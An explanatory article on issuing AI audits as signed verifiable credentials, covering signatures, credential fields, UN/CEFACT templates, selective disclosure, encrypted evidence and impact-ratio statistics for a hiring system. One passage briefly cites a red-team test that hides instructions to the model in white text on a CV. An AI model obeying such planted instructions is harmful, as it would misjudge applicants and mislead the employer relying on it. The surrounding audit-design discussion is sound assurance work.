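# Verifiable credentials for AI audits: packaging fairness audits, red-team reports and safety assessments so that outsiders can check them

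## What an audit credential is and what it can show

An audit credential is a digitally signed, machine-readable statement of what an auditor examined in an AI system or the organisation running it, what method they used, and what they found. It is a kind of verifiable credential, which is a set of claims with a cryptographic proof showing who issued them and that nobody has altered them since. Most work on verifiable credentials concerns people's diplomas, licences or proof of age. Using them for AI audits is newer, and very few organisations have tried it.

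A hypothetical example shows why an audit credential would be useful. An employer screens job applications with a system built on a language model, which makes it the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on people. The developer that supplies the system has paid an outside auditor to examine it. When a rejected applicant asks whether anyone has checked the system for bias, the employer emails her a PDF with the auditor's logo on it. A company thinking of buying the same system gets a PDF from the developer's sales team, and a regulator finds one in a bundle of compliance documents. The three PDFs may not be copies of the same report. Anybody with a PDF editor could have pasted in the logo or improved a bad number, and the cover gives the product's name but not the version the auditor examined.

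Real certificates have some of the same problems. In April 2026, CIS, a certification body in Vienna, issued Semantic Web Company a PDF certificate marked valid until 2029 (CIS, 2026). Its small print refers readers to a search page on the CIS website, the only place that shows whether the certificate is still valid. This works for one certificate but is tedious for a buyer comparing dozens of suppliers, and it assumes the reader already knows that CIS and its website are genuine.

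An audit credential puts facts such as the version number and test result in named fields, so a program can read them and compare them with the system actually running. Signing a PDF report would deal with forgery, and PDF software has offered signatures for years, but a program can't reliably extract those facts from prose.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The common hash function SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba. For "Hello", the result begins 185f8db3 and has no visible relation to the first. The result is still 64 characters long for a long report or an enormous model file. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, so a reader who has the right hash can check whether a file matches the original.

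A hash doesn't show who wrote the file, so the auditor also signs it. To do this, the auditor creates a pair of linked keys, which are very large numbers, then keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The auditor might write, "Screening system, version 3.1. Lowest impact ratio: 0.78." An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often, so 0.78 means the least-selected group was selected at 78% of the most-selected group's rate. The auditor's software hashes this statement and combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature. Anyone can then use the public key to check whether the signature matches the statement.

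If a salesman changes 0.78 to 0.87, the hash changes and the check fails. He can't make a new signature in the auditor's name without the auditor's private key. He could sign the altered statement with his own key, but that signature would pass only under his own public key, so anyone checking the statement must know which public key belongs to the auditor. The auditor's competence is a separate question, usually addressed by accreditation, an authority's formal recognition that an auditor can do a stated kind of work.

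This arrangement has three roles. The issuer signs the credential, the holder keeps it and shows it to others, and a verifier checks it before relying on it. *A Decentralized Approach towards Responsible AI in Social Ecosystems* (Chu, 2021) explains these roles with a hiring example. A college issues a digital diploma, a job applicant keeps it in a digital wallet, and a company that screens candidates with AI checks it without contacting the college. When the screening AI is itself audited, the auditor is the issuer, the developer is the holder, and the applicant becomes a verifier, along with the buyer and the regulator.

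*AgentDID* (2026), a design for identifying AI agents, divides a credential's life into four steps: the holder requests it, the issuer signs it, the holder presents it and the verifier checks it. At the third step the holder also signs a fresh random number chosen by the verifier, which stops an eavesdropper from replaying a recorded presentation. This matters a great deal for a diploma, because the verifier wants to know that the person presenting it is the graduate. It matters less for an audit credential, which the developer will often want to circulate freely and which a stranger can pass on with little harm. The verifier of an audit credential needs to link it to a particular piece of software, which is much harder than linking a diploma to a person.

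### What auditors would put in one

A fairness audit is mostly numbers: how often the system selected people from each group, the ratios between those rates, and the data and period behind them. In *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) want reports on every AI system to include at least one overall fairness measure and one broken down by subgroup. They also want notes on why the developer chose those measures, any stand-ins for missing data about protected traits, and known limits.

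A red-team report describes what happened when people tried to make the system misbehave. For the screening system, a tester might hide instructions to the model in white text on a CV. The report should state what access the testers had, how much time they had, what they tried and what worked. Developers tend to keep much of this private because others could reuse a working attack.

Safety assessments are broader and rely more on judgement. The assessor looks at test results, safeguards and sometimes the developer's procedures, then decides whether the risks are acceptable and, if so, under what conditions.

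Many of the PDFs now in circulation are certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The access-control firm Suprema obtained one in July 2026. *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control* (Lagonsin, 2026) notes that the standard assesses how an organisation governs AI, not how well a product performs. The certificate held by the firm Auditdata (2026) states that it does not authorise the labelling of products. An applicant who received such a certificate would learn something about the developer's policies but nothing about the impact ratio.

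### Authentic, sound, and about this system

Suppose the applicant receives a credential instead of a PDF, and its signature is valid. If she has the auditor's correct public key and nobody else has the private key, the signature shows that the statement is authentic, meaning that it came from the auditor and nobody has edited it.

She doesn't yet know whether the audit was any good. A signature can be just as valid on a careless audit as on a careful one, and applying cryptography to the finished report can't fix a sample that was too small. To judge the audit's quality, she has to look at who did the work and what evidence they had.

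*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) offers one way of grading this for audits of AI agents. It scores an audit on the independence of the auditor (P), the substrate on which the audit runs (S) and the quality of the evidence (E), and takes the lowest of the three as the grade:

grade = min(P, S, E)

On the scale for auditors, self-review scores 0, a second team in the same organisation scores 1, a separate firm hired by the audited company scores 2, and a third party such as a regulator scores 3. The auditor in the example would score 2 for independence. If its only evidence was an account that the system generated about itself, E is 0, and so is the grade, which is the lowest of the scores, however respectable the firm. The paper provisionally suggests a minimum of 2 on each scale for high-risk uses. It also requires a named human to issue the opinion, and that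 person must have the authority to withhold it. I would not rely on the exact numbers, but taking the minimum seems right, because independence can't make up for missing evidence.

The audit may also not apply to the system that rejected her. The auditor examined version 3.1. If the developer has since shipped 3.2 with a rewritten prompt, the signature on the old credential still passes, because nothing in the credential has changed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends giving each finding a validity period and revisiting it sooner if the system changes. An expiry date helps, but it can't reveal a change made the week after the audit.

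Further evidence can show whether the system in use is the one that was approved. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a public agency that signs a list of hashes for the approved model, scoring rubric, prompt template and software, and enters the list in a transparency log, an append-only public record. When the system starts up, a protected area of the processor measures what it has loaded and signs the result, which an outside verifier compares with the list. This check would detect a swapped prompt but not a change in the pool of applicants. If the auditor tested the screening system on applications for warehouse jobs and the employer uses it to hire nurses, every hash can match even though the reported ratio means very little.

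### From verifiable claims to signed audits

The best-known case for making AI developers' statements checkable is *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, April 2020). It pointed out that ethics principles were not binding and that outsiders could seldom tell whether a company was following its own. It called on developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely. "Version 3.1 had a lowest impact ratio of 0.78 on this test set" qualifies, but "We treat all applicants fairly" is too vague.

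The first of their ten recommendations was a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits. Others covered red-team exercises, audit trails and secure hardware. They also conceded that some important claims can't be verified, and that governments and standards bodies would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

"Verifiable" has a weaker meaning in "verifiable credential" than in the 2020 sense of "verifiable claim". It means that a reader can check who made the claim and whether the wording is intact. A signed statement that a system is "ethical" can therefore be a valid verifiable credential, even though it is useless as a verifiable claim. A useful audit credential needs to be verifiable in both senses.

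Chu combined verifiable credentials with audits in 2021. In his scheme, the authority behind a regulation audits a service provider and, if the provider passes, issues it a verifiable credential. The provider can show the credential to customers, or customers can demand it before they agree to terms. Chu did not implement the scheme and called the work a sketch of preliminary ideas. He expected the verifiability of the data to allow much stronger trust in audits without complex third-party arrangements. That seems too hopeful, because customers still have to take the authority's word that the audit was thorough. And because only a pass produces a credential, a provider that failed twice before passing would look the same as one that passed the first time.

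In *Providing Assurance and Scrutability on Shared Data and Machine Learning Models*, Barclay, Preece and colleagues (2021) describe a system they built, the AI Scrutineer. It gives a machine-learning model a bill of materials, which lists the datasets and people involved in making it. The model's publisher fills in the list and signs it as a verifiable credential, which is held by a software agent representing the model. When a practitioner, such as a doctor using a diagnostic model, opens a web page or scans a QR code, a second agent requests the credential, checks it and displays the contents with a green tick. If someone later discredits a dataset, its issuer can revoke the dataset's credential, and the page can warn the practitioner.

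The team tested this on a demonstration model from Google researchers. Software pulled the model's name, overview and version automatically from the production pipeline, while the team supplied simulated metadata for other parts of the list. The system issued, verified and displayed the credentials as intended. The team had not yet evaluated it with engineers, end users or policymakers, and running a permanent software agent for every model and dataset remained an open practical problem.

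In the AI Scrutineer, the model's own publisher issues the credentials without an auditor, and the design assumes that the practitioner trusts the publisher to be accurate. One of the paper's sample credentials has two fields, a hash of a dataset and the entry "Data Ethically Sourced: YES". The hash identifies the dataset that the credential describes, but the "YES" is a signed opinion about how the data was sourced.

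CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, later wrote up the idea as a reusable design pattern. In its *Verifiable RAI Credential* (RAI means responsible AI), a trusted authority, such as a government agency or a leading company, issues credentials about AI systems, their components, their developers or their operators. A companion pattern, *Verifiable Claim for AI System Artifacts*, suggests that auditors issue certificates for systems or models through a platform that also handles disputes. It warns about the cost and the reliance on third parties that may not be trustworthy.

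CSIRO lists two drawbacks of the credential pattern: credentials can be forged, and organisations may set them once and forget them. Signatures deal with forgery fairly well, but neglect is harder to address because an outdated credential still looks valid. CSIRO also names two known uses of the pattern, a Microsoft identity product and Malta's national AI certification scheme, but does not show that either has issued a signed credential reporting an AI audit.

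### How far practice has come by late 2026

The general standards for verifiable credentials are well developed. The World Wide Web Consortium's data model reached version 2.0 as a formal Recommendation in May 2025, according to the references in *A Verifier-Centric Conceptual Model for Digital Credential Ecosystems* (2026). The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID for Verifiable Credential self-certification to launch Feb 2026* (2025) reports that 38 jurisdictions had, by December 2025, selected a related family of specifications for issuing and presenting credentials. These standards are not specific to AI, and they do not define what an audit credential should contain.

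Some related technology is already in use. Version 1.0 of a tool for signing model files came out in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). NVIDIA now signs each model version it publishes, using a list of file hashes with one signature over the whole bundle. A buyer can use the signature to confirm that the files are the ones NVIDIA released, but not to check how the model behaves. Signing evaluation results along with the files was still a plan when Google (2025) described the project that spring. The company Indicio issues verifiable credentials to AI agents, according to *AI Identity* (2026), but these cover an agent's capabilities, permissions and origin.

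TRACE, an open specification that the Linux Foundation took on in August 2026, is closer to auditing. It produces a hardware-backed record of the software an agent ran, the policies in force and the tools it used. *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) reports nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE's reference library within ten weeks. An auditor could use these records as evidence, but they don't contain an auditor's findings.

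The nearest commercial product is from EQTY Lab, whose software can issue an "AI audit and lineage certificate" that a browser checks instantly, according to a company announcement carried by AIwire (2024). A case study from Hedera, whose public ledger stores the records, describes attestations of compliance for each agent. The software checks a system against preset controls and certifies the result, which may be useful but differs from an outside auditor deciding what to test and issuing the findings under its own name.

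BSI, the British standards and certification body, launched assurance schemes in October 2026 that cover high-risk biometrics, the performance of language models and product risk management, according to *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026). An earlier announcement, *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*, raised the prospect of a "wild west" of unaccredited providers, a concern that favours accredited providers such as BSI. Companies that pass AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, get a certificate, an audit report and a badge for the website footer (Fin, *AIUC-1 Certification*), though anyone can copy the badge.

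Public sources show no established auditor issuing its fairness audits, red-team reports or safety assessments as verifiable credentials, though a private pilot could easily go unnoticed. Hillier (2026), in *AI Governance Verified*, complains that ISO/IEC 42001 "does not produce a verifiable artefact" and proposes a signed attestation to provide one. His document is an individual draft with no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which hosts it, and he writes for Certisyn, the company behind the proposal.

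Computing time is unlikely to be what holds auditors back. Attestix, a small open-source project that issues credentials for AI compliance, reports a median of 3.2 milliseconds to produce one. But auditors are far from agreeing on what a credential should contain. In 2026, Wasi and colleagues were still arguing for a shared machine-readable format for AI risk information. Until auditors settle on one, a buyer's software could verify the signatures on two fairness audits but have no way to compare their results.

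## The fields, signatures and evidence links of an audit credential

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets many of the web's technical standards, has already settled the outer form of a verifiable credential. Sporny, Longley and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0*, define the fields that any such credential can have, whether it describes a graduate, a battery or a piece of software. They leave each trade to decide what its own credentials should report. A fairness-audit credential for the screening system might look like this, with the hashes and signature cut short:

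```json
{
  "@context": [
    "https://www.w3.org/ns/credentials/v2",
    "https://auditor.example/terms/v1"
  ],
  "id": "urn:uuid:6f1c2a9e-3b57-4d80-9c14-7a2e5d0b8f63",
  "type": ["VerifiableCredential", "FairnessAuditCredential"],
  "issuer": "did:web:auditor.example",
  "validFrom": "2026-09-01T00:00:00Z",
  "validUntil": "2027-08-31T23:59:59Z",
  "credentialSubject": {
    "id": "urn:example:screening-system:3.1",
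    "version": "3.1",
    "releaseHash": "zQmR7f...",
    "testedOn": "2026-07-14",
    "testPopulation": "Warehouse job applications",
    "lowestImpactRatio": 0.78
  },
  "credentialSchema": {
    "id": "https://auditor.example/schemas/fairness-v1.json",
    "type": "JsonSchema"
  },
  "credentialStatus": {
    "type": "BitstringStatusListEntry",
    "statusPurpose": "revocation",
    "statusListIndex": "4127",
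    "statusListCredential": "https://auditor.example/status/3"
  },
  "evidence": {
    "id": "https://auditor.example/evidence/0417.enc",
    "type": "FairnessTestRecords",
    "digestMultibase": "zQmW2k..."
  },
  "proof": {
    "type": "DataIntegrityProof",
    "cryptosuite": "eddsa-rdfc-2022",
    "created": "2026-09-01T09:00:00Z",
    "verificationMethod": "did:web:auditor.example#key-1",
    "proofPurpose": "assertionMethod",
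    "proofValue": "z4Sm6z..."
  }
}
```

The format is JSON, plain text in which every piece of information has a name. The W3C model requires four of the top-level fields (`@context`, `type`, `issuer` and `credentialSubject`) and some form of cryptographic proof. The other fields are optional, and software can ignore them and still conform to the standard. A buyer's program might therefore accept this credential without opening the evidence link.

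The `@context` field lists files that define the credential's terms. The list always starts with the W3C's own file, and here the auditor has added another for terms such as `lowestImpactRatio`. That term needs a definition because the lowest ratio could come from comparing men with women, ethnic groups with each other, or every combination of sex and ethnicity, which will usually give the worst figure. Two auditors who each write their own file could use the same term for different calculations.

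The `type` field identifies the kind of credential. The `issuer` field holds an identifier that the auditor chose for itself, in this case a decentralised identifier (DID). Software can use the DID to look up the public keys of whoever controls it. Anyone can create a DID, so the field doesn't establish that the issuer is a real auditing firm.

`credentialSubject` contains the claims and identifies what they are about. A graduate is usually both the subject and the holder of a diploma, but here the developer holds a credential about its product. The W3C model allows this, and one of its examples is a pet owner who holds the pet's credentials. A version number is only a label, so the example credential adds a hash of the released files. One credential can describe several subjects, but an auditor who has examined both the system and the developer's procedures would do better to issue two,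 so that it can withdraw one without the other.

The validity dates apply only to the credential, so the example records the date of the auditor's tests separately. If the firm took six months to write up its results, a credential with only `validFrom` would make the tests look more recent than they were.

The `credentialSchema` field links to a machine-readable list of the fields that a credential of this type must have and the values they can take. Field names are easy to get wrong. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1* (Alkhraishi, Andrieu and colleagues, 2026), a draft guide to the W3C standards, includes a sample credential with a field called `alumnusOf`, but its sample schema requires `alumniOf`, so the credential would fail the check. A schema for fairness audits could reject a credential that lacks a version number or gives an impact ratio of 7.8, but it couldn't detect that a ratio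 of 0.87 should have been 0.78.

`credentialStatus` points to an entry in a list where the auditor records whether it has withdrawn the credential. `evidence` gives the location and hash of the supporting records. `proof` holds the signature and its date, and identifies the key and method used to sign.

### The UN's conformity credential as a template

The W3C fields would suit any subject, but the closest existing template for the audit itself comes from international trade. UN/CEFACT, the United Nations body for trade facilitation and electronic business, is developing the UN Transparency Protocol, a family of credentials about products and their supply chains. For example, a certifier or test laboratory can use one of them, the Digital Conformity Credential, to report whether a battery's carbon emissions meet an industry rulebook. It is a W3C verifiable credential with a more detailed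 `credentialSubject`.

UN/CEFACT's *Conformity Credential* sets out seven requirements in version 0.6.0. Each has a fairly natural counterpart in an AI audit:

| Requirement | In a battery certificate | In the screening system's fairness audit |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised issuer (must) | The certifier signs the credential | The auditing firm signs it |
| Assurance level (must) | Any government or accreditation body that backs the assessment | The auditor's accreditation, or a statement that it has none |
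| Object assessed (must) | The battery, with its product number | Version 3.1, with a hash of the release |
| Criterion (must) | The rulebook's emissions calculation and any threshold | The definition of the impact ratio and any threshold from a law or contract |
| Conformance (must) | True or false | Whether the ratio meets that threshold |
| Measured value (should) | Emissions per kilowatt-hour | 0.78 |
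| Evidence (may, and its hash should accompany it) | Instrument recordings | Selection records and test code |

UN/CEFACT uses "assurance level" to mean the official backing behind an assessment, so an accredited firm that spent an afternoon with a demo account could enter the same code as one that spent a month with the model's weights. An AI audit credential therefore needs another field for how much confidence the auditor's access and methods support. The auditor also writes the accreditation entry, and UN/CEFACT treats it as an unverified claim until the reader has checked it by following its link to the accreditation body.

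A related field gives the assessor's relationship to what it assessed. According to the meeting notes in UN/CEFACT's *Conformity Group*, members agreed in June 2026 to return to the standard categories of first, second and third party, plus "unspecified". A regulator and an independent firm paid by the developer could both count as third parties, even though the regulator is more independent. An AI credential should state who paid for the audit, because the category may not show this.

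Version 0.6.0 requires a true-or-false verdict and only recommends giving the measured value. UN/CEFACT's schema for version 0.7.0 requires the assessed performance and makes the verdict optional. In August 2026 the conformity group accepted wording that lets an assessor report a figure, such as a carbon emission value, without passing or failing the product. This is better for fairness audits because a buyer can use the figure 0.78 even where no law sets a threshold, and "true" alone would hide how close the system came to failing.

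The newer schema also has upper and lower tolerances for each measurement. An auditor could use them to report that the ratio is between 0.72 and 0.85, allowing for sampling error. The measurement has no field for the confidence level, so the auditor would have to put "95% confidence interval" somewhere else, perhaps in the assessment's list of conditions. UN/CEFACT's *Core Vocabulary* gives jurisdiction, material type and test method as examples of these conditions. The same list could record that the test covered only applications for warehouse jobs.

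Identifying the audited object is harder for software than for batteries. The UN/CEFACT template allows the object to be a product, a facility or an organisation. The screening system is a product, while a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 concerns an organisation. The conformity group decided against a separate category for processes in version 1.0, and its chair pointed out that a process lacks a verifiable unique identifier. But much of what happens to an applicant depends on a process, in which the employer sets the cut-off score and its recruiters may overrule the system. An auditor using this template would have to describe that process within the scope of a product or organisation audit.

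A UN field that records whether the assessor itself verified the product's identity would be very useful here. An auditor who tested the screening system over the internet may have had only the developer's word that version 3.1 was producing the answers, in which case the entry should be "false".

The 0.7.0 schema is looser than the requirements in the table. It accepts a credential with no expiry date or status entry, and an assessment that doesn't name a product. The list of assessments is also optional, so a credential could pass the schema check with a title and an issuer but no findings. A version for AI audits should make all of these fields compulsory. It would also have to accommodate the many AI auditors who work to their own methods, because the schema already requires the name of the scheme whose rules the assessor followed. The group's August notes do, however, include an option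 for an assessor to declare that it runs the scheme itself.

In early December 2026, UN/CEFACT had still not released version 1.0 of the United Nations Transparency Protocol (UNTP), which it had once planned for June 2025. The European Commission's *United Nations Transparency Protocol* gives 13 July 2026 as the end of the public review of version 0.7.0, and UN/CEFACT's *Technical Specifications* then promised version 1.0 by 1 September. The review produced 132 issues. On 24 September, UN/CEFACT's *UNTP General Updates* reported that another three to five weeks of work remained and that there was no fixed release date. Version 0.7.0 is suitable for pilots but not for production, and UN/CEFACT no longer maintains version 0.6.0. An auditor could borrow the design now but should expect field names to change.

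The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, has begun another possible template. Its *Eclipse Conformity Assessment Policy and Credential Profile* takes its terms from ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for conformity assessment. Under one of the profile's rules, a credential counts as a declaration if its holder is also its issuer, so a developer that signed its own fairness results could not present them as a certification.

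### Signing inside or around the credential

A signature covers an exact sequence of characters, but the same JSON data can take many forms. These two lines mean the same thing to a program:

```json
{"version":"3.1","lowestImpactRatio":0.78}
{ "lowestImpactRatio": 0.78, "version": "3.1" }
```

The two lines have completely different hashes. If the auditor signed the first line and the developer's database exported the data as the second, the signature check would fail even though the facts were the same.

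An enveloping proof avoids the problem by keeping the original characters intact. In the common JOSE format, software encodes a short header and the credential, signs the two together, and joins the three parts with full stops as `header.credential.signature`. The verifier checks the signature against the encoded header and credential exactly as received, then decodes the credential. COSE does much the same in a compact binary form, which helps when the credential has to fit in a QR code.

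An embedded proof sits inside the JSON, as in the example above. Before signing, the auditor's software puts the credential into a standard form, a step known as canonicalisation. It does the same to the proof's own details, such as the date and the key reference, leaving out only the signature value. It hashes both and signs the two hashes joined end to end:

signature = Sign(private key, H(proof details) ‖ H(credential))

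The verifier's software repeats the standardising and hashing, then checks the signature against the result. The signature also covers the proof details, including the signing date, so changing the date invalidates the signature.

The W3C suites offer two standard forms. JCS sorts the field names, removes the spaces and hashes the resulting text. RDFC converts the credential into a list of separate claims, replaces the short names with the full ones from the `@context` files, sorts the claims and hashes them. If someone edits the auditor's definitions file so that `lowestImpactRatio` points to a different term, the signature check would fail under RDFC but pass under JCS, where the signature covers the file's address but not its contents. An auditor who uses JCS should therefore also publish a hash of the definitions file.

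An embedded proof leaves the credential readable in any text editor and easy to store in a database. It also makes multiple signatures easy to add. Alkhraishi and colleagues describe both sets of independent proofs and chains of proofs that a verifier must check in order. A lead auditor could countersign a specialist's work this way. The drawback is that the signer and the verifier both need canonicalisation software that produces identical output every time.

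Enveloping proofs are simpler to implement and can use widely available JOSE libraries. UN/CEFACT signs its sample battery certificate this way. A buyer has to decode the credential before reading it, but this is a small inconvenience with the right software. An enveloping proof is probably the better choice for an auditor issuing its first credentials with a single signature.

### Containers from software engineering

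An auditor who works with a developer's engineers may first encounter the formats that software teams use for signed statements. One comes from in-toto, an open framework for recording how people built and tested a piece of software. An in-toto attestation lists one or more files by hash, names a type of report and includes the report. A signed wrapper protects the exact characters of the attestation, so the format needs no canonicalisation.

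The compulsory hash prevents vague claims about "the screening system", but it is a problem when the developer lets the auditor query the model and won't hand over any files. It also makes no sense for an audit of an organisation. The basic statement has no standard fields for the issuer, expiry or withdrawal, so a reader has to work those out from the signing key and whatever the report type adds.

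CycloneDX started as a format for listing a software product's components, which can include AI models and datasets. Version 1.6, released in 2024, added attestations that connect each requirement in a standard to claims and evidence. Assessors can score how well the product conforms and how confident they are in that judgement. The format also has dedicated fields for counter-claims and counter-evidence, which the W3C and UN formats lack. These would be useful in a safety assessment with mixed test results. The format is cumbersome for someone who only wants an impact ratio.

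The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has developed signed statements for supply chains under the name SCITT. Each statement has a COSE signature, lists the issuer and subject in its header, and can contain any kind of document. The main advantage is that the issuer can submit a statement to a transparency log and get back a receipt, which is a signed proof that the statement was entered in the log.

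An auditor can combine these formats. The W3C credential is the best to give a buyer or applicant, because general-purpose software can already find its issuer, expiry date and status. The auditor's test software could produce in-toto attestations as supporting evidence, and the credential could link to them by hash. To also get a log receipt, the auditor can put the finished credential inside an IETF signed statement.

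### Showing only part of a credential

Suppose the credential also names the three employers whose job applications the auditor used. The developer wants to show a buyer the impact ratio but has promised those employers confidentiality. It can't just delete their names, because the signature check would then fail.

SD-JWT, an IETF format for selective disclosure, solves this with hashes. For each field that the developer may hide, the auditor's software generates a random string called a salt and hashes it with the field's name and value:

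hash = SHA-256(salt, field name, value)

The auditor replaces the field in the credential with the hash, signs the credential and gives the developer the salts and values separately. To reveal a field, the developer sends its salt, name and value to the buyer, whose software recomputes the hash and looks for it in the signed credential. If the developer withholds a field, the buyer sees only its hash. The worked examples by Sporny and colleagues use 22-character salts, which can hold 128 random bits.

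The salt is needed to stop the buyer from guessing hidden values. If an auditor hid the ratio by publishing the plain SHA-256 hash of "0.78", the buyer could find it in a fraction of a second by hashing all 101 two-decimal values from 0.00 to 1.00. A third decimal place would raise the number to only 1,001. The buyer could identify an employer almost as quickly by hashing the names on a list of large companies, and a hidden "yes" or "no" would take two guesses. With a random 128-bit salt, the buyer would have to try each guess with about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible salts. Every field needs its own salt, because the developer reveals a field's salt along with its value.

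With BBS signatures, the auditor signs the whole list of claims once. The developer can then use that signature to derive a proof that reveals only the claims it wants to show, without going back to the auditor. Two verifiers who compare such proofs can't tell from the cryptography that they came from the same credential. This protects a person who proves her age at several websites, but does little for the developer of the screening system, who wants everyone to recognise the product. Salted hashes are simpler and hide the employers' names just as well.

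Either method lets the developer mislead buyers. If the audit found a ratio of 0.94 between men and women and 0.78 between ethnic groups, and the auditor let the developer hide either figure, the developer could show buyers only the 0.94, and the signature would still be valid. The auditor has to prevent this when it issues the credential. The W3C's selective-disclosure suites let an issuer mark some claims as mandatory, and in SD-JWT any field that the issuer leaves unhashed is always visible. The version, scope, date, every headline result and any serious failure should stay visible. Names, contract details and working attacks can be optional.

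A commenter in the UN review raised the same tension, citing both minimal disclosure and the cherry-picking of results. The conformity group concluded that it couldn't change the basic architecture. One member suggested making the minimum required fields easier to see, but version 0.7.0 requires so few findings that this would not stop a determined developer from cherry-picking.

### Encrypted evidence

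Some evidence is too bulky or sensitive to go in a credential. For the fairness audit, this evidence might include thousands of applications, each applicant's group and the system's scores. UN/CEFACT suggests storing such files elsewhere and putting a link and a hash in the credential. If necessary, the files are encrypted, and the assessor releases the decryption key on request.

In the running example, the auditor would encrypt the test records, upload the encrypted file and put its hash in the `evidence` field. Anyone could download the file and confirm it hadn't changed since the audit, but nobody could read it without the key. If a regulator questioned the 0.78 ratio, the auditor could send the key over a secure channel, and the regulator could recalculate it from the original records.

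The hash of an encrypted file doesn't always prove which records the file contains. With some common encryption modes, including AES-GCM, a dishonest auditor can construct one file that decrypts to different contents under two keys, then give the regulator the key that produces the more flattering records. To rule this out, the auditor can also put a salted hash of the unencrypted records in the credential. Without the salt, someone could guess short or predictable records and check the guesses against the hash.

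Nobody can take back a key after releasing it, so the auditor should encrypt applicants' personal data with a different key from the test code, which more people may need to see. The parties also have to agree on who keeps the keys. A developer that held the only copy could refuse an awkward request, and a small auditing firm might close before the credential expired. An independent custodian could hold a copy under written rules about who may have it. The UN protocol describes six patterns for controlling access, from fully public access to access for authenticated readers, but the auditor and developer still have to define in their contract who qualifies.

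### Standards still in draft

In 2025, the W3C made formal standards of its core documents, including the data model, the framework for embedded proofs and the specification for JOSE and COSE envelopes. Alkhraishi and colleagues list two specifications that are technically complete but remain Candidate Recommendations. The one for linking credentials to schemas needs a second independent implementation, and the one for BBS signatures depends on the IETF finishing the underlying method. In 2026, the W3C group began revising some of its documents and added new ones, including a format for stating which organisations an authority recognises as issuers.

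Another of the newer specifications covers signatures that should withstand quantum computers. Most signatures today depend on elliptic curves, and a large enough quantum computer could work out an auditor's private key from the public key. Alkhraishi and colleagues report that experts see a small but meaningful probability of this by the early 2030s, and that some organisations have set themselves deadlines as early as 2029 to change their systems.

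This matters even for a credential that expires in 2027, because a lawsuit over a rejected application could depend on the credential years later. By then, anyone who had broken the auditor's key could sign a new credential and date it 2026. The auditor can guard against this by attaching a quantum-resistant proof alongside the ordinary one, but the extra proof helps only if verifiers require it, since a forger would leave it out. A separate draft on forgery defence has issuers publish lists of compact fingerprints of the credentials they have already issued, so a later forgery would be missing from the list.

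The draft suites support four quantum-resistant methods, whose signature sizes vary widely. An ML-DSA-44 signature takes 2,420 bytes and the smallest SLH-DSA signature takes 7,856, compared with 64 for an ordinary EdDSA signature. The difference matters on a printed certificate, because the largest QR code holds 2,953 bytes, but hardly matters in a file sent to a buyer.

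## Writing a fairness audit as claims that can be checked

The 0.78 in the example credential was the lowest of several impact ratios in the screening system's audit. Another comparison in the audit covered 2,000 applicants for warehouse jobs. The system selected 480 of the 1,200 applicants in group A, or 40%, and 264 of the 800 in group B, or 33%. Dividing 33% by 40% gives an impact ratio of 0.825.

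An American auditor would probably compare this ratio with 0.80, because under the four-fifths rule US federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, note that this is a rule of thumb and not the legal standard for discrimination. Still, an auditor could apply it and sign a credential that reports only "conforms". If the system had selected nine fewer people from group B, the auditor would have had to write "does not conform".

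A 95% confidence interval shows how much of the result could be luck. If the auditor repeated the test on many fresh samples and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio:

standard error = √(1/264 − 1/800 + 1/480 − 1/1200) ≈ 0.062

95% interval = 0.825 × e^(±1.96 × 0.062) ≈ 0.73 to 0.93

The interval excludes 1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the gap between the groups. But it includes 0.80, so the system could be on either side of the threshold. If the true ratio were exactly 0.80, samples of this size would give a ratio of 0.825 or higher nearly a third of the time. To get the whole interval above 0.80 at these selection rates, the auditor would need about 31,000 applicants. A buyer who sees only "conforms" can't tell how uncertain the result is.

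### Choices that change the ratio

The word "selected" needs a definition. The screening system gives each applicant a score, the employer sets a cut-off, and a recruiter picks interviewees from the people above it. An auditor could count everyone who clears the cut-off as selected, or only those who get an interview. New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since 2023, but Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules leave open whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole decision process. The ratio also depends on the cut-off. If the cut-off is so low that everyone passes, the ratio is 1 whatever their scores. An employer with a stricter cut-off than the auditor's could get a much worse ratio from the same software.

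The same data can give a lowest ratio above or below 0.80, depending on which groups the auditor compares. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) includes a made-up audit of 2,571 applicants. Comparing men with women gives a ratio of 0.979. Among racial and ethnic groups the lowest ratio is 0.84, and among combinations of sex and race it is 0.789, for Native American or Alaska Native women. The software selected seven of the 17 women in that group, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The rule also lets an auditor leave out of the ratios any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, if the auditor justifies this in writing. Leaving out the three combinations below 2% raises the lowest ratio to 0.806.

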